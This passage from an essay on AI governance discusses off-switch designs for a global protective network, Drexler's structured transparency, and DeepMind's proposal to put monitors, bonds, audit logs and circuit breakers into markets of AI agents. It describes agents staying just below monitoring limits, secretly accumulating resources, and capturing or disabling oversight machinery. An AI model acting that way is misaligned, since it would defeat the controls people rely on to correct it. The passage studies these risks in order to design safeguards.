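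Governments have already begun to make such choices. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the government's work with the companies on encryption is smart and proactive. This intervention shows that officials can restrict dangerous abilities without a treaty or a new law. But people who don't know about a restriction can't challenge it, and the US government has much less influence over developers in other countries.

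### Could the protector itself be prepotent?

A worldwide network of sensors, robots and weapons might transform the Earth as much as humanity has. If nobody could switch it off, it would meet Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI, however well it protected people.

If the network is easy to switch off, attackers will try to do that first, but if it is impossible to switch off, people can't correct its mistakes. The strict test allows designs between these extremes, such as an off switch that requires many people to act together.

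Suppose 15 governments and other institutions each hold a key. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any particular key. When everyone wants to switch the network off, there is a 10 per cent chance that any particular key doesn't work. If these chances are independent, the best number of keys to require is somewhere in the middle:

| Keys needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that a united humanity doesn't have enough |
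|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 54% | Almost none |
| 8 of 15 | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 15 of 15 | Almost none | 79% |

One company might make all 15 keys, and a flaw in its design could give an attacker all of them. The network's machines also have to obey the keys, so people would need to test a real shutdown, perhaps one region at a time. Even then, people's dependence on the network for protection against plagues or drones could make it unstoppable in practice.

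Another approach would be to make protection a bounded task. Each region's security service could stop after a year unless its people voted to renew it, with regions voting in different months so that the whole world never lost its defences at once. People could then end a service by doing nothing. But attackers would know in advance when to try to influence each vote, and making renewal automatic would remove the safeguard.

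Drexler admitted that his brief analysis raised more questions than it could explore. They included who should set security policy, how firmly to entrench a constitution, and whether different systems of law could coexist under one security system. He also left open how the interests of powerful, cautious governments might align well enough to create such a system.

### Drexler's later answers

His later work deals mainly with how rivals might come to trust such arrangements. In *Security without dystopia*, Drexler (2024) proposed structured transparency, in which inspectors receive only the information they need. For example, a program could examine a laboratory's orders and report only whether the laboratory had bought the ingredients for a nerve agent, without revealing its customers or research. Countries could similarly prove that they were keeping to an arms agreement without exposing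 all their military secrets.

This would make the surveillance in his 2019 plan less threatening, and the power to inspect could be made revocable. The same approach helps less with enforcement. A treaty can limit what an inspector sees, but a security service able to stop a hostile army also has physical power over everyone else.

Drexler also argued in *AI Prospects*, a series of online articles, that the prospect of much greater wealth could reduce the incentives for greed and conflict, even when countries have to divide that wealth between them. Suppose two powers each expect AI to make them 1,000 times richer if they keep the peace. If one of them seized nine tenths of the total, it would become 1,800 times richer. If each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it, the gain from peace is ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 and the gain from a successful seizure is ln 1800 ≈ 7.5. Peace is then the better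 choice if an attempted seizure has more than about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all the new wealth.

The argument depends on that last condition. If the loser of the conflict would still get a tenth of the new wealth, the attempt is worth making whenever the chance of losing is below about 27 per cent. This threshold is the same whether the total has grown 1,000-fold or not at all. On these assumptions, greater wealth discourages conflict only if the conflict could destroy that wealth.

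In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that uncertainty also pushes governments to cooperate, because one that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has reason to prefer an agreement to a gamble. But the same uncertainty could frighten a government into acting first, which is why verification is so important to his plan.

### Rules for a whole network of agents

A global security service would try to contain dangerous systems from outside. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes putting safeguards into the markets where AI systems deal with one another. It starts from the "patchwork hypothesis" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, with no single agent having it. The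 paper cites Drexler's services as a precedent.

The argument is partly economic. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so customers use cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. General ability could then grow gradually as agents learned to find and hire each other, or suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator. The change might go unnoticed, because tests of individual agents would show nothing new. People might also be part of the patchwork, doing small physical jobs for agents that set the goals.

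The hypothesis was more natural when it first appeared in December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted then that most models couldn't yet complete software tasks that take people three hours. OpenAI's agents now complete some research tasks that take longer than that. The more a single model can do, the less general ability depends on a patchwork. But a network of very capable agents could still do things that none of them could do alone, so the proposed safeguards don't depend on whether general ability first appears in a single model or a network.

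#### Market rules

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a sandbox, a controlled market with guarded connections to the internet, banks and essential infrastructure. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and a registered role that limited which tools and data it could use. An agent registered to write reports, for instance, couldn't run code without going through a checkpoint.

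Fees and bonds would discourage harm that market prices would otherwise not reflect. An agent that filled a shared database with material 95 per cent identical to what was already there would pay a high fee, because the duplicates would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

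A bond of size *B* deters an owner who could gain *G* from cheating only if

*qB* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of getting caught. If cheating would bring in $1 million and the overseer catches one cheat in ten, the bond has to exceed $10 million. This could work for fraud. It is much less useful against a catastrophe, because no company could deposit enough to cover the harm, and an owner who wanted the catastrophe wouldn't care about the money.

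Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could drive out careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope customers will pay more for certified agents. They admit this is difficult because it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

#### Audits and automatic halts

Each agent's decisions would go into a log that nobody could secretly alter. Every entry would include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would also invalidate all the later ones. Investigators could then trace an accident back through a long chain of agents. Such logs and identities rely on cryptography, so their designers would need to be able to replace it if someone found a weakness.

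Monitoring software would look for groups of agents that solved problems no member could solve alone, especially if the group was also gathering resources and communicating more closely. Agents might learn to stay just below any fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend changing the limits and keeping them secret.

If the monitors detected a dangerous pattern, such as a sudden rise in transactions or in the creation of new tools, circuit breakers would respond automatically. They might start by raising the price of each transaction or slowing particular agents, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity until people worked out what was wrong. The response has to be fast because a person might take five minutes to read an alert and act, and in that time a process that doubles every ten seconds would grow about a billionfold.

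Stopping an agent must also stop the work it has passed on to others. If an agent has hired ten agents and each of those has hired ten more, stopping only the first leaves 110 running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task, so that overseers can stop the whole chain.

#### What has anyone tested?

The paper contains no experiments on the framework, and Tomašev and colleagues write that many of its measures still need development. Some of the ideas have been tried elsewhere. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic pause in futures trading worked partly because one exchange handled all the trades in those futures. A sandbox has the same advantage only if agents can't do business outside it.

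That may be the hardest condition to meet. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research programme, points out that if a sandbox arose without deliberate design and had completely open boundaries, its agents would be taking part in the existing human economy. Each connection to the outside makes the market more useful but also gives a dangerous process another way out. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with prototypes for narrow, well-defined uses to find out which connections are safe.

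*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) discusses the patchwork hypothesis and notes that verifying the safety of each agent does not assure the safety of the whole system. It makes detecting such collective abilities a goal for extending its own governance design. A useful test would put thousands of agents in a sandbox, secretly include a group instructed to accumulate resources, and measure how often the monitors found the group before it controlled, say, a tenth of the market.

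The central machinery would be a tempting target even if it passed. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork of agents with general ability, could capture the market's directory, monitors and circuit breakers, then disable them or use them as weapons. Whoever could halt every agent could choose to halt only their rivals' agents. Dividing that power among several independent bodies would make capture harder but slow the response to a process that doubles every ten seconds. One compromise would let any one body order a brief pause but require a majority to extend it or to shut out anyone's agents permanently.
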